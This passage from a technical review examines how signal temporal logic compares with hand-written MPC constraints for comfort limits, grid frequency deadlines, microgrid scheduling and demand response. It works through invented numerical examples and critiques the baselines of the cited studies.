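| Always inside the band | on, off, on, on, off, on | 22.7, 23.3, 23.0, 22.7, 23.3, 23.0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| At most two consecutive steps outside | on, on, on, off, off, on | 22.7, 22.4, 22.1, 22.7, 23.3, 23.0 | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| No limit on excursions | on, on, on, on, off, off | 22.7, 22.4, 22.1, 21.8, 22.4, 23.0 | 1.75 | 0.25 |

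Letting the house leave the comfort band briefly raises solar use by 20%. The house uses the same 2 kilowatt-hours in every case, so the gain comes entirely from moving the cooling to sunnier time steps.

Every plan that stays inside the comfort band also satisfies the looser rule that allows brief excursions, so with the same model and objective, the best plan under the looser rule tracks solar output at least as well. If Wu and colleagues compared their controller with one that had to stay inside the band, better tracking would be expected from the looser rule alone, whether or not it was written in temporal logic. A like-for-like baseline would be ordinary MPC that allows the same excursions.

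The rule can also allow more than 20 minutes outside the band, because the controller checks the temperature only every ten minutes. A house that is outside the band at two consecutive checks may have been outside for almost 30 minutes. To guarantee the 20-minute limit, the rule can allow only one check outside the band.

Getting back into the band depends on the weather. In the second plan, the house must warm by at least 0.4 degrees in the fourth step, and the controller can only switch the cooling off and wait. Clouds that reduce solar power also reduce the heat coming through the windows. If the house warms by only 0.3 degrees, it stays outside the band for a third step and breaks the rule. A controller that has to guarantee the time limit would need to stop cooling earlier and would use less solar power.

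### The same rule without temporal logic

Wu and colleagues say that STL allows such temporal constraints "in contrast to most, if not all, control mechanisms", including traditional MPC. This is a fair description of controllers that use fixed temperature limits, but not of what MPC can do. An engineer can write the rule by hand with one 0/1 variable $z_k$ for each step and one sum for each group of three steps:

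$$22.5 - (1-z_k) \;\le\; T_k \;\le\; 23.5 + (1-z_k), \qquad z_k + z_{k+1} + z_{k+2} \ge 1.$$

These are switches like those in the first section, except that setting $z_k$ to 0 loosens the band by 1 degree instead of disabling it. The first pair of inequalities therefore also keeps the temperature within 1 degree of the band, which the STL formula needs a second condition to do.

Each new plan must account for the recent past. If the house was outside the band at steps 2 and 3, the engineer fixes $z_2$ and $z_3$ at 0, and the constraint $z_2 + z_3 + z_4 \ge 1$ then requires the house to be back inside at step 4.

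Control engineers already use constraints of this kind without temporal logic. *Linear Model Predictive Control for a planar free-floating platform* (2023) describes a platform whose thrusters may fire for at most 0.3 seconds at a time. The controller uses steps of 0.1 seconds and limits the sum of any four consecutive on/off variables to three. The Oak Ridge rule is the same type of constraint, with "house outside the band" in place of "thruster on".

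Each cooling unit already needs a binary (0/1) variable at every step, so the problem is mixed-integer even without the hand-written rule. *A Distributed Optimization Framework to Regulate the Electricity Consumption* (2023), which schedules household appliances, also solves a mixed-integer problem even before it lets temperatures leave the comfort range. With a one-hour horizon and ten-minute steps, 100 on/off units need 600 binary variables, and the rule adds another 600. The larger problem may take longer to solve, but the 100-house controller had almost all of each ten-minute step to spare.

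Automatic translation could produce a larger problem than the hand-written version. The original STL translation described in the first section gives each threshold condition its own 0/1 variable at every step. The band has a lower and an upper limit, so a six-step plan would need twelve variables per house, while the hand-written version needs six. The later translation by Kurtz and Lin needs two for each group of three alternatives, which also comes to about twelve. The hand-written version needs fewer because overlapping groups share variables.

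### Penalizing the discomfort instead

The standard alternative is to penalize slack in the comfort limits, here for each degree-minute (a sixtieth of a Kelvin-hour) outside the band. The penalty needs no 0/1 variables beyond those for the equipment.

In the invented house, the second plan has 5 degree-minutes of discomfort and the third has 13. Suppose the controller minimizes grid energy plus a penalty for each degree-minute. If the penalty is equivalent to 0.035 kilowatt-hours of grid energy, the controller chooses the second plan, with two steps outside the band. Above 0.05 kilowatt-hours, it stays inside the band, and below about 0.031, it chooses the third plan, with four steps outside.

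An engineer might therefore choose a weight of 0.035 and find that it gives short excursions. Suppose that on another day the sun can also run the unit fully in the fourth step. Staying inside the band now uses 0.5 kilowatt-hours of grid energy, while running the unit for all four sunny steps uses none but adds a discomfort penalty of 13 × 0.035 = 0.455. Because 0.455 is less than 0.5, the controller lets the house stay outside the band for four consecutive steps. A heavier penalty would prevent this, but above the threshold that Liebeskind and colleagues describe, a proportional penalty acts like a strict limit and permits no excursions when the house could stay inside the band. No single weight lets the house leave the band for 20 minutes and prevents it from staying out for 40 in all conditions.

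Shi and Jones's controller is between the two, with a discomfort budget that the user sets in Kelvin-hours. With a budget of 5 degree-minutes per hour, the invented house would choose the second plan on the first day. A budget can be a single linear constraint on the slack, so it needs no new 0/1 variables. It does not limit how long the house stays outside the band, since a house could use its 5 degree-minutes by being a tenth of a degree too cold for 50 minutes. The occupants would probably not notice that, but they might notice 20 minutes at a full degree below the band, which the duration rule allows. If the aim is comfort rather than compliance with a stated time limit, the budget may be the better constraint as well as the easier one to compute.

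### What the language contributes

STL has an advantage for this rule because, as Raman and colleagues point out, a limit in minutes stays the same when the step length changes. In the hand-written version, an engineer who moves from ten-minute to five-minute steps has to widen each window from three steps to five. A team that uses the rule in many buildings with different step lengths could save some work with STL. It could also avoid a mistake that would be easy to miss, because a controller with the wrong window length still runs and produces plausible temperatures.

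Automatic translation saves little manual work here, because the window constraint takes one line in most optimization software. Engineers also have other ways to turn logical rules into constraints. *Model Predictive Control of Discrete-Continuous Energy Systems via Generalized Disjunctive Programming* (2020) describes a controller for a building with a thermostat. Earlier researchers had converted the thermostat's switching logic into a MILP using ordinary true/false logic and big-M constraints. The paper instead uses generalized disjunctive programming, in which the engineer writes the alternatives directly as groups of constraints joined by "or".

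Wu and colleagues argue from what the language can express. In their abstract, they report better tracking, but not fewer programming errors or less engineering time. The benefits of readability and reuse are therefore plausible for this rule, but the study that introduced it did not measure them.

A small change to the requirement can reverse the advantage. The Oak Ridge kind of rule limits the length of each excursion but not the total time outside the band. A house could repeatedly spend two steps outside and one inside, and so be outside for two-thirds of the afternoon. A household might prefer a limit of one hour outside in every three. With the variables above, this takes one inequality for each three-hour period, requiring at least 12 of its 18 values of $z_k$ to be 1. STL has no operator for counting. For a fixed set of steps, an engineer could instead require every selection of seven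 steps to include at least one inside the band, but 18 steps give 31,824 such selections. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extends the language to cover total time within an interval.

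## Frequency support in power grids and microgrids

The Oak Ridge comfort rule limits how long a house can stay outside its temperature band. Power engineers set similar limits on frequency, but over seconds or less. Zhang, Olama and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Distributed Energy Resources in Microgrids with Temporal Logic Specifications*, note that protective relays respond to both the size and the duration of a deviation, and that most grid codes allow brief excursions. They cite a rule that a microgrid generator's speed must not deviate by more than 1.5 Hz for 0.1 seconds. Temporal logic looks well suited to requirements like this.

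The frequency of an AC grid follows the speed of its rotating generators. Engines or turbines push the generators round, and the loads hold them back. If the loads draw more power than the engines supply, the difference comes from the energy of the spinning rotors, which slow down. With $x$ for the deviation from normal frequency,

$$M\,\frac{dx}{dt} = P_{\text{supply}} - P_{\text{demand}} - D\,x.$$

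$M$ is the inertia of the rotors, and a larger $M$ makes the frequency change more slowly. $D$ measures how much loads such as motors reduce their power draw when the frequency falls. Most wind turbines, solar panels and batteries connect through electronic converters and do not respond to frequency unless programmed to. As these sources replace conventional generators, the frequency falls faster and further after a fault.

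### What area control error measures

Large grids are divided into areas, which trade power on a schedule and are each responsible for balancing their own supply and demand. A low frequency reveals a shortage somewhere but not which area caused it. Area control error (ACE) adds the missing information:

$$\text{ACE} = (\text{exports} - \text{scheduled exports}) + \beta x.$$

Here $\beta$ is the area's automatic response to frequency, in megawatts per hertz. It combines the response of the loads with that of the governors, the devices that give an engine more fuel or steam when it slows down.

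Suppose areas A and B each have a $\beta$ of 500 MW per Hz, and B loses a 100 MW generator. The frequency settles 0.1 Hz below normal, with each area's automatic response covering 50 MW of the loss.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Exports above schedule (MW) | 50 | −50 |
| $\beta x$ (MW) | −50 | −50 |
| ACE (MW) | 0 | −100 |

Area A's error is zero because its extra exports equal the support it should provide at that frequency. Area B's error equals the generation it has lost. Standard automatic generation control accumulates each area's error over time and adjusts that area's generation until the error returns to zero.

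### A deadline for the control error

The second case study by Raman and colleagues adds an STL controller to automatic generation control in a grid with two areas. Linear equations describe each area's governor, turbine and generator, and the flow of power between the areas. The controller chooses how much extra "ancillary" power each area receives, within limits on its size and on how fast it can change. It minimizes the sum of the squares of this power, subject to a formula that for each area amounts to

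$$\text{always:}\quad |\text{ACE}| \ge 0.01 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{eventually within } [0,\tau]:\; |\text{ACE}| < 0.01.$$

The deadline $\tau$ is 5 seconds in one simulation and 10 in the other. (The brackets in the published formula do not pair up, so a reader has to guess how its conditions group. A short formula can still be hard to check.)

Raman and colleagues present their result as a plot of the error in the first area, which meets both deadlines. They do not report the step length, horizon, solution time or amount of ancillary power used. They compare results for the two deadlines but include no comparison with another controller, and they use no hardware.

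The grid model came from an ordinary MPC controller by Maasoumy and others, which was an obvious baseline. That controller uses ancillary power to minimize the control error itself. It has no deadline and does not penalize ancillary power, so it would probably use more than the STL controller to correct small errors. Comparing the two would therefore have measured the effect of the different objective as well as that of the deadline. A like-for-like baseline would keep the STL controller's objective and state the deadline in hand-written constraints.

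Those constraints are simple because the formula's "whenever it is outside" condition is redundant. If the error is within the limit now, it is within the limit at some point in the next $\tau$ seconds. The formula therefore requires only that every stretch of $\tau$ seconds include a moment within the limit. This is the Oak Ridge comfort rule with a different quantity and time scale, so the same hand-written constraints work.

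The formula has the same loophole as the comfort rule, because it is satisfied even if the error drops below 0.01 for only one step every five seconds.

### When a deadline needs 0/1 variables

Suppose that a generator fails in a small microgrid and the frequency drops to 0.5 Hz below normal. (The numbers are invented.) The governors remove a tenth of the remaining deviation every second, and each megawatt from a 3 MW battery raises the frequency by 0.1 Hz per second. With $d_k$ for the number of hertz below normal after $k$ seconds, $u_k$ for the battery's power and $\ell_k$ for any additional load, both in megawatts,

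$$d_{k+1} = 0.9\,d_k + 0.1\,(\ell_k - u_k).$$

The frequency must be within 0.2 Hz of normal in five seconds. Without the battery, it would still be 0.295 Hz low at five seconds. The plan that uses the least battery energy waits four seconds and then supplies 0.95 MW for one second. This brings the frequency exactly to the limit, and the frequency then continues to recover without the battery. The single bound $d_5 \le 0.2$ produces this plan, and the problem is a linear program.

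Suppose a 1 MW pump will run from second 3 to second 6. The plan that uses the least battery energy depends on whether the frequency must stay in the band after returning to it. The table gives this plan for each version of the rule.

| Rule | Battery energy (MW-seconds) | Hz below normal at seconds 3 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Return within five seconds and stay | 3.65 | 0.36, 0.43, 0.20, 0.20, 0.18, 0.16, 0.15, 0.13 |
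| Whenever outside, return within five seconds | 2.59 | 0.36, 0.20, 0.28, 0.35, 0.32, 0.29, 0.26, 0.20 |

The "return and stay" requirement can be written as fixed bounds, $d_k \le 0.2$ from second 5 onwards. A plan that returns sooner and stays also satisfies these bounds, so they exclude no plan that the requirement allows. They are linear and need no 0/1 variables.

The second rule, which has the same form as the one in the two-area study, leaves open when the frequency returns to the band. In the plan that uses the least battery energy, the frequency returns at second 4, the pump pushes it out again, and it returns at second 10. To find this plan, the optimizer has to compare return times, which requires 0/1 variables or a separate linear program for each combination. If the engineer fixed the first return at second 5, the battery would have to supply 2.85 MW-seconds, 10% more than in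 this plan. The second rule uses 29% less battery energy than the fixed envelope, but the frequency is in the band at only two of the first ten seconds instead of six.

A fixed envelope can therefore replace a deadline if the clock starts at a known moment and the frequency has to stay in the band once it has returned. Both conditions are common in frequency control. A controller usually acts after it has measured the dip, so it can count the five seconds from then. An operator who wants the frequency back within five seconds normally also wants it to stay there. The 0/1 variables are needed if the frequency is allowed to leave the band again, or if the controller can influence when or whether it first leaves.

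*Koopman Temporal Logic and Model Predictive Control of Nonlinear Systems* (Hirose, Mochiyama and Susuki, 2026) simulates a sudden 30-volt surge in a power converter for aircraft. The average voltage had to return to 280 volts within 5 milliseconds, or two cycles of the AC supply, and the current amplitude could not fall below 40 amperes in the meantime. A standard predictive controller that aimed for 270 volts but had no deadline took longer than 5 milliseconds. Two controllers with the deadline in their specification met it. These results show the value of including the deadline, but they do not isolate the effect of temporal logic because the study, like most, lacks the necessary baseline, which here would be the standard controller with a bound of 280 volts at the second cycle.

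One of the two successful controllers used STL and 0/1 variables. The other, by Hirose and colleagues, avoided the 0/1 variables by predicting robustness with a model fitted to 33,000 samples of simulated data and requiring the prediction to be at least zero. This reduces the problem to a quadratic program, but the constraint is only as reliable as the prediction. The faster of two solvers took 14.3 milliseconds on average. The controller has to update once per AC cycle, every 2.5 milliseconds, so it would need to be about six times faster to run in real time on the same computer.

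### Storage that steadies generators after a fault

In *Optimal Energy Storage Control for Frequency Regulation under Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), Xu, Julius and Chow use energy storage to stabilise two generators after a short circuit. They extended the work in a journal version, *Energy Storage Controller Synthesis for Power Systems With Temporal Logic Specifications* (2019). Both papers use metric temporal logic, which is closely related to STL and has the same timed operators.

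During a short circuit the generators cannot deliver their full power to the grid, so they speed up. Relays disconnect the faulty line after 0.19 to 0.20 seconds, but by then the generators may be turning too fast to settle back into step with the rest of the grid. The model has two generators, rated at 82 and 160 MVA, connected to a grid so large that nothing they do affects its frequency. A storage system sits near each generator. The requirement, counted from the moment the relays clear the fault, is

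$$\begin{aligned}&\text{always:}\quad \omega_1 \le 10 \;\text{ and }\; \omega_2 \le 10,\\ &\text{always within } [2,T]:\quad |\omega_i| \le 2 \;\text{ and }\; |\delta_i| \le \pi/2 \quad (i = 1, 2).\end{aligned}$$

$\omega_i$ is a generator's deviation from normal speed in radians per second, $\delta_i$ is the angle by which its rotor leads or lags the grid, and $T$ is 10 seconds. The speed limits correspond to frequency deviations of about 1.6 Hz at first and 0.32 Hz after two seconds. These limits are looser than those in the example in the papers' introductions, which are 0.2 Hz within 2 seconds and 0.02 Hz within 20.

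The formula contains no "eventually" or "until", so it is a fixed envelope. With the study's 0.1-second steps, it becomes 850 bounds on speeds and angles, none of which needs a 0/1 variable.

The problem is hard because the power that a generator delivers depends on sines and cosines of the rotor angles. Xu and colleagues choose the storage power so that it cancels these nonlinear terms, which leaves linear equations with a new input $v$. The 850 bounds are then linear in $v$ too. But the controller minimizes the amount of storage power used, which is still a nonlinear function of $v$, so the optimization problem is not convex.

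The team solves the problem by gradient descent. The computer simulates a plan and finds the moment and the condition with the lowest robustness. If that robustness is too low, the computer adjusts the plan to raise it; otherwise, it adjusts the plan to use less storage power. The team repeats the search from several starting points because a single search may stop at a local optimum. A standard nonlinear solver could take the same bounds directly, but neither paper does this.

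Robustness is useful here because the plan has to work for a range of starting states when the exact fault-clearing time of the relays is unknown. The team proves that motions which start close to the simulated one stay close to it. If the simulated motion satisfies the formula with enough margin, these nearby motions do too, so one simulation covers every clearing time between 0.19 and 0.20 seconds. But an engineer could get the same margin by tightening each limit, as with the library's temperature bounds. Ordinary robust MPC does the same when it plans for a "tube" of possible motions around the predicted one.

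The 2017 paper's only baseline is the system without storage, which loses synchronism soon after the relays clear the fault. This shows that these generators need some form of support. The 2019 version adds a comparison between two of the team's own controllers. One follows the precomputed plan, and the other uses a feedback rule derived from 1,001 points along that plan, with different settings in different regions. The team simulated 20 recoveries and disturbed the input during the first 0.2 seconds of each. The first generator's speed fell below the limit of −2 radians per second under the precomputed plan but stayed above it under the feedback rule. Both controllers had the same temporal-logic formula, so the improvement is due to feedback.

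The guarantee covers one short circuit at one place, in a simplified model. The published optimization problem also sets no limit on the power or energy of the storage systems, so its solution could require more than a real battery can supply. Xu and colleagues suggest that controllers with precise timing could earn more in markets that pay for fast and accurate frequency support, but give no estimate. All their tests were simulations.

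Later papers add wind power. *Controller Synthesis of Wind Turbine Generator and Energy Storage System* (2019) coordinates turbines and storage when the wind varies at random. *Provably Correct Controller Synthesis of Switched Stochastic Systems with Metric Temporal Logic* (2021) applies a similar method to a network with a thermal plant, a wind farm, two storage systems and limits on the power in each line. To reduce computation, the method first plans without the line limits, then adds only those that the plan violates. In the example, the first plan overloaded one line, so the next formula included a limit for that line. Engineers use the same shortcut in ordinary optimization with many constraints.

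### A diesel generator and two wind turbines

Zhang and colleagues simulate a microgrid with a 2 MW diesel generator and two 1 MW wind turbines. A turbine can briefly supply extra power by letting its rotor slow down. The controller decides when to switch this support on and off, so it needs a 0/1 variable for each turbine at every step, however the requirement is written. With steps of 0.02 seconds over 4 seconds, that makes 400 variables.

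The scenario is a sudden shortfall of 700 kW, which by the published parameters makes the frequency fall initially at about 1 Hz per second. If both turbines switch on their support immediately, they add about 260 kW and slow the fall to roughly 0.7 Hz per second. This extra power comes from the kinetic energy of the rotors and halves in about 2.5 seconds as the rotors slow down.

The controller minimizes the time that the support is on, plus a charge for each time it starts. Ordinary bounds keep the frequency within 0.5 Hz of normal and limit how far the turbines slow down. The temporal-logic formula adds a deadline of one second for larger deviations:

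$$\text{always:}\quad |x| \ge 0.45 \;\Rightarrow\; \text{eventually within } [0,1]:\; \text{always } |x| \le 0.45.$$

Zhang and colleagues describe this in words as a requirement to get below 0.45 Hz within a second. The formula is stricter because its second "always" also requires the frequency to stay below that level, so it lacks the loophole in the two-area formula.

The formula also reduces almost entirely to a fixed envelope. The frequency deviation must be at most 0.45 Hz at every step from one second after it first crosses that value. The controller can slightly influence when this happens, since early support from the turbines delays the crossing. An engineer could simulate the dip without support to find the earliest possible crossing, then apply the bound from one second after it. This is slightly stricter than the formula but needs no 0/1 variables beyond the 400 for the turbines.

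The team used the BluSTL toolbox to translate the formula and commercial solvers to solve the resulting MILP. They translated another logical condition by hand. To count the starts, they needed a variable $z_k$ that is 1 only if the support was on at both the current and the previous step:

$$z_k \le b_k, \qquad z_k \le b_{k-1}, \qquad z_k \ge b_k + b_{k-1} - 1.$$

Support starts at step $k$ if $b_k - z_k = 1$. So the optimization problem contains both automatically translated and hand-written logic, and the paper does not report any difficulty caused by the hand-written part.

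Zhang and colleagues compare three schedules. The first keeps only the ordinary bounds, the second adds the formula, and the third replaces the formula's 0.45 Hz with 0.435 Hz to provide a margin. The turbines have to provide support for longer as the requirements get stricter. Each schedule meets its own requirements in the optimizer's simplified model. The team then ran the second and third schedules on a detailed nonlinear simulation of the microgrid. The third satisfied the one-second rule, but the second broke it, even though the simplified model predicts the turbines' power well.

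The difference between the first two schedules measures the effect of adding a deadline, which ordinary constraints could also have imposed. The second schedule's failure is more informative because it shows that minimizing effort, as in the library example, leaves the plan so close to the limit that a small modelling error is enough to break the rule. A proof about the simplified model would not have prevented this. The remedy, a margin of 0.015 Hz, is ordinary constraint tightening. The team left a systematic way of choosing the margin to future work.

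The controller computes a schedule in advance for the worst expected fault and updates it as conditions change, so it doesn't have to solve the MILP during the emergency. When the measured frequency indicates a fault of about that size, the controller carries out the stored schedule, which does not adapt to the fault that actually occurs.

The 2018 study used no hardware. *Hardware-in-the-loop Testing of Signal Temporal Logic Frequency Control in a Microgrid* (Ferrari Maglia, Olama and Ollis, 2020) reports tests that connect real equipment to a simulator running in real time. Such tests can reveal delays and communication faults that a pure simulation misses, although the microgrid itself is still simulated.

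### Managing a microgrid over hours

Over hours rather than seconds, a microgrid's controller decides when to charge the battery, run the generator, buy power from the main grid and disconnect less important loads. Ordinary schedulers already treat this as a mixed-integer problem, partly because energy losses make the battery's stored energy follow one equation when it charges and another when it discharges.

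Many timed rules for a microgrid add little to such a problem. The table gives four invented rules, with time in hourly steps. $E_k$ is the energy in the battery at step $k$, and $b_k$ is 1 when the load the rule covers is connected.

| Rule | Constraint written by hand | New 0/1 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Keep at least 200 kWh in the battery in case the main grid fails | $E_k \ge 200$ at every step | None |
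| Never disconnect the cold store for more than two hours in a row | $b_k + b_{k+1} + b_{k+2} \ge 1$ | None |
| The main grid has failed at hour 6: reconnect the clinic by hour 8 and keep it connected | $b_k = 1$ from hour 8 | None |
| Charge the battery to at least 950 kWh at some point in the day | $E_k \ge 950 - 950\,(1 - z_k)$, with the 24 values of $z_k$ adding up to at least 1 | 24 |

The second rule has the same form as the comfort rule for homes, but it needs no new variables because "connected" is already a 0/1 variable. Only the last rule in the table enlarges the problem, and Kurtz and Lin's compact translation would reduce its 24 variables to five.

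We found no published comparison, through 2026, between an STL energy manager and an ordinary mixed-integer scheduler for the same microgrid. The closest work is *Iterative Optimization-based Control of a Class of Mixed Logical Dynamical Systems*, which combines STL requirements with a model of a microgrid with energy losses. It compares two formulations of the problem, a standard MILP and one suited to a new iterative method. In a simulated case study with MPC, the iterative method was significantly faster on longer horizons, and the speed would matter most for plans with many steps or many devices. Both formulations include the STL requirements, so the comparison does not show whether the microgrid would have run more cheaply or reliably without them.

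*Power management via STL specifications of a DC microgrid integrating renewables* examines a railway station that recovers energy from braking trains and also has renewable generation, a connection to the main grid and storage devices with different characteristics. The study writes the rules for coordinating this equipment in STL, includes them in an MPC controller and tests the controller in numerical simulations. A station like this may suit automatic translation better than the frequency examples do, because it has several kinds of equipment and constraints at more than one level of control. Researchers could test this by having an engineer write the MILP by hand from the same rules, then comparing the working time, errors and problem size with those of the automatic translation.

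## Demand response with vehicle fleets and household appliances

Demand response has to get a service similar to a diesel generator's from thousands of small devices, each with its own limits, whose owners bought them for something else. An air conditioner, for example, can only be on or off and has to keep its home within a temperature range. Coffman, Bušić and Barooah (2021), in *A unified framework for coordination of thermostatically controlled loads*, describe the task as coordinating these on/off decisions so that total consumption follows a signal from the grid while every consumer gets the service they expect. With 10,000 units, there are $2^{10,000}$ combinations of on and off at every step.

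Sending the same instruction to every unit works badly. In *Safe control of thermostatically controlled loads with installed timers*, Mehta, Sinitsyn and colleagues (2013) simulated 10,000 air conditioners whose thermostat settings all rose by 1 degree at once. Power fell, as intended, but then swung up and down for several hours because the change had pushed many units into the same phase of their cycle.

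### Replacing the equations with a finite table

One formal approach, called abstraction-based synthesis, divides the system's possible states into a finite number of boxes and works through all of them by computer. Suppose the heater in the hypothetical room from the first section can only be off or at full power, and the controller must bring the temperature to between 20 and 22 degrees.

1. Divide the temperature range into boxes half a degree wide.
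2. For each box and heater setting, find every box that the room could be in half an hour later. At full power, a room between 18 and 18.5 degrees ends between 19.7 and 20.15, so it may land on either side of 20.
3. Work backwards from the target. Full power brings any room between 18.5 and 20 degrees into the target range in one step. It brings any room between 17 and 18.5 degrees into the target range or one of those boxes, so these rooms need at most two steps. Rooms between 15 and 17 degrees need at most three.
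4. Store the chosen setting for each box.

The controller is then a lookup table, and its guarantee covers every temperature in each box instead of a few simulated ones. The guarantee is somewhat cautious. A room at 18.4 degrees would reach 20.06 in one step, but the table guarantees success only in two, because the same box contains rooms at 18. Smaller boxes reduce this problem, but each extra quantity in the model multiplies their number. If each quantity is divided into 100 parts, a model with four quantities has 100 million boxes.

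### Electric cars after a large power loss

*Formal Controller Synthesis for Frequency Regulation Utilising Electric Vehicles* (Wooding, Vahidinasab and Soudjani, 2020) applies this method to the British grid, in response to the blackout of 9 August 2019. A lightning strike that day led to the loss of more than 2,000 MW of generation. The frequency fell to 48.8 Hz, and automatic relays disconnected over a million customers.

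The simulated event is a sudden loss of 2,000 MW. The grid model has four quantities, one for frequency and three for the power stations' response. The team divided each quantity into steps of 0.05, which gives about two million boxes. They allowed 21 levels of support from the cars, from 0% to 100%. The backward search took about half a minute for each controller.

The model represents the fleet of 25,000 cars as a single number, the share of its power that is in use. Under the published parameters, each car contributes 28 kW if it can only stop charging and 56 kW if it can also feed power back, which gives 700 or 1,400 MW in total. A British home charger typically delivers about 7 kW, so stopping 700 MW of home charging would take about 100,000 cars. The model does not represent individual cars, their battery levels or their departure times, so it does not address the difficulty of coordinating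 thousands of devices.

Wooding and colleagues state the requirements in linear temporal logic, a predecessor of STL. British rules require the frequency to stay at or above 49.2 Hz and, after an exceptional loss, to return to between 49.5 and 50.5 Hz within 60 seconds. They designed their controller for a different formula, which keeps the 49.2 Hz minimum but requires the frequency to enter a wide band and then a narrow one. For cars that can feed power back to the grid, the lower limits of these bands are 49.70 and 49.85 Hz.

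The baseline is an ordinary controller that ignores frequency deviations of up to 0.15 Hz and increases the cars' support in proportion to larger ones. It meets the 60-second rule with both kinds of charger. It misses only the team's narrower band, because it settles at 49.72 Hz with cars that can feed power back. The formal controller reaches 49.85 Hz by using more of the cars' power.

The baseline would probably have done the same with a stronger setting. In the published model, the rest of the grid makes up 6,000 MW for each hertz of deviation once the frequency has settled. At 49.85 Hz, that covers 900 MW of the loss and leaves 1,100 MW for the cars, or 79% of their capacity. The baseline would supply that much if its 0.15 Hz dead zone were removed and its response were about 2.6 times as steep. The team tried eight widths for the dead zone but reports no tests with a steeper response.

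The formal guarantee is also weaker than the British rule, because the controller's formula contains "eventually" without the 60-second limit. The team describes both stages of the synthesis as searches for a way to reach a band, so the evidence for the 49.2 Hz floor apparently comes from simulation. As printed, the formula also has no "always" before its two return conditions, so they apply only at the start, when the frequency is still 50 Hz and neither condition requires anything.

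### Counting appliances instead of tracking them

Nilsson and Ozay (2017), in *Control Synthesis for Permutation-Symmetric High-Dimensional Systems With Counting Constraints*, require every appliance to stay within its temperature range. They use counting constraints, which limit how many devices can be in a given condition at once. They express a cap on total demand as "at most 6,000 devices are on" and the comfort requirement as "at most zero devices are outside their temperature range".

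The method divides temperature into boxes, as in the room example, but uses one set of boxes for all identical devices. It makes no difference to the grid which of two identical air conditioners is on, so the computer records only how many devices are in each box and how many of those should be on. These counts change by addition, so the model is linear, and each constraint becomes a linear inequality. The result is an integer optimization problem whose size does not depend on the number of devices.

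The devices can satisfy the constraints indefinitely by repeating fixed cycles. Suppose an air conditioner cools its room by 1.5 degrees per step when on, and the room warms by 1 degree per step when it is off. With two steps on and three off, the temperature goes from 24 to 22.5, 21, 22, 23 and back to 24, so the unit can repeat this cycle forever while keeping the room between 21 and 24 degrees. If 1,000 such units are spread evenly, with 200 at each of the five points in the cycle, exactly 400 are on at every step. If the points hold 300, 200, 200, 200 and 100 units, as many as 500 are on at once. The optimizer searches for an initial switching sequence that moves the units from their present temperatures to a spread that respects the cap.

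In the appliance simulation, Nilsson and Ozay controlled 20,000 units in two equal classes, with a temperature range of 21.3 to 23.7 degrees. The opening sequence lasted an hour. One plan kept at most 6,000 units on, and another kept at least 6,700 on. For comparison, a controller that could switch units arbitrarily fast could keep as few as 5,595 or as many as 7,045 on.

No solution time is reported for the appliances. In a separate numerical example with 4,941 boxes, the average time was between 7.8 and 13.2 seconds for every fleet size from a hundred to a billion, with no clear upward trend. If the whole-number problem is too hard to solve, the planner can solve a linear program and round the result. Rounding may violate a limit by some number of devices, but that number does not grow with the fleet, so the error matters less in a larger fleet.

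### A guarantee added to ordinary MPC

The 2017 method computes a plan for one starting situation and does not correct it afterwards. Jang, Ozay and Mathieu (2022), in *An Invariant Set Construction Method, Applied to Safe Coordination of Thermostatic Loads*, use the same counts in a model predictive controller that replans every 40 seconds. They also add the minimum on and off times that protect compressors. A terminal constraint requires each plan to end with the units spread across safe cycles that they can keep repeating.

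The simulation has 460 air conditioners in two groups. The units had to follow a 90-minute signal from PJM, a US grid operator, while a cap on total power protected voltages on the local network.

| Controller | Power cap | Minimum on and off times | Tracking error (kW) | Average computing time per step (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC with all limits but no terminal constraint | Kept until infeasible, after about 15 minutes | Kept | Not reported | Not reported |
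| MPC that follows a signal cut off at the cap, without safety limits | Exceeded | Kept | 395 | 2.2 |
| Terminal constraint that ignores minimum times | Kept | Broken by 12% of units at an average step | 440 | 131 |
| Terminal constraint that includes minimum times | Kept | Kept | 437 | 73 |

The controller in the top row lacks the terminal constraint but is otherwise the same as the guaranteed controller. At first it followed the signal more closely, by leaving units off while their rooms warmed up. Eventually so many rooms were near their upper limit that no way of switching the units could satisfy both the temperature limits and the cap. The guaranteed controller avoided this by turning some units on early.

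The comparison gives good evidence, at least in simulation, that a formal guarantee can prevent a failure that occurs under ordinary MPC. But computing time is a serious obstacle, because a controller that needs 73 seconds to compute a plan cannot replan every 40 seconds. Jang and colleagues say that their implementation cannot yet run live.

### How much of this STL covers

Neither the car study nor the appliance studies use STL, and the appliance controllers use no temporal logic. STL could express the appliances' temperature ranges, power caps and minimum running times, but the size of the problem is an obstacle because a standard translation creates separate constraints for each device. The counting method avoids this by not distinguishing between identical devices.

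The Oak Ridge study of household cooling combines STL with demand response, but its abstract doesn't mention a large fleet. By the earlier count for that kind of controller, 20,000 cooling units over six steps would need 120,000 binary variables for switching and another 120,000 for the comfort rule. STL research therefore seems to cover only a small part of demand response.

Temporal logic could still be useful on top of the counts. Nilsson and Ozay mention an extension with temporal-logic formulas about numbers of devices. Such a formula could require that whenever more than 5,000 units are on, fewer than 4,000 are on at some point in the next ten minutes. The controller could choose when to comply within that time, so translating the formula automatically might save some work. The problem would still be small enough to solve only because the devices are grouped.

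### Timers and ordinary aggregate planning

Mehta and colleagues prevent the oscillations after a grid signal by putting a timer in each thermostat. Suppose the grid needs a two-minute cut in demand. Units that are on when the signal arrives switch off for two minutes and then switch back on. Units that are already off next switch on two minutes later than they otherwise would have. Every unit is then about two minutes behind its old schedule, so the units' cycles stay staggered.

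In a simulation of 10,000 air conditioners, power dropped to zero for two minutes and then returned to normal without large swings, while the rooms' temperature ranges shifted by about 0.1 degrees. With 25,000 units, a controller with a forecast of the next few minutes used pulses of 35 to 40 MW to cancel random fluctuations in demand. Real air conditioners need about 20 seconds to change state safely, which limits how sharp these pulses can be.

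"Safe" in the paper's title means free of later oscillations, which the paper supports with simulations rather than a proof. The scheme doesn't cap total power, and a timer can take a room outside its temperature range. In another version, units stay on for up to 30 minutes after they would normally switch off. According to the published model, a unit with the basic parameters would cool its room to nearly 2 degrees below the lower limit.

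Other hand-designed schemes do respect each device's limits. In *Demand Response of a TCL population using Switching-Rate Actuation*, by Totu, Wisniewski and Leth, the controller sets the rates at which refrigerators randomly switch on and off, within each unit's normal constraints.

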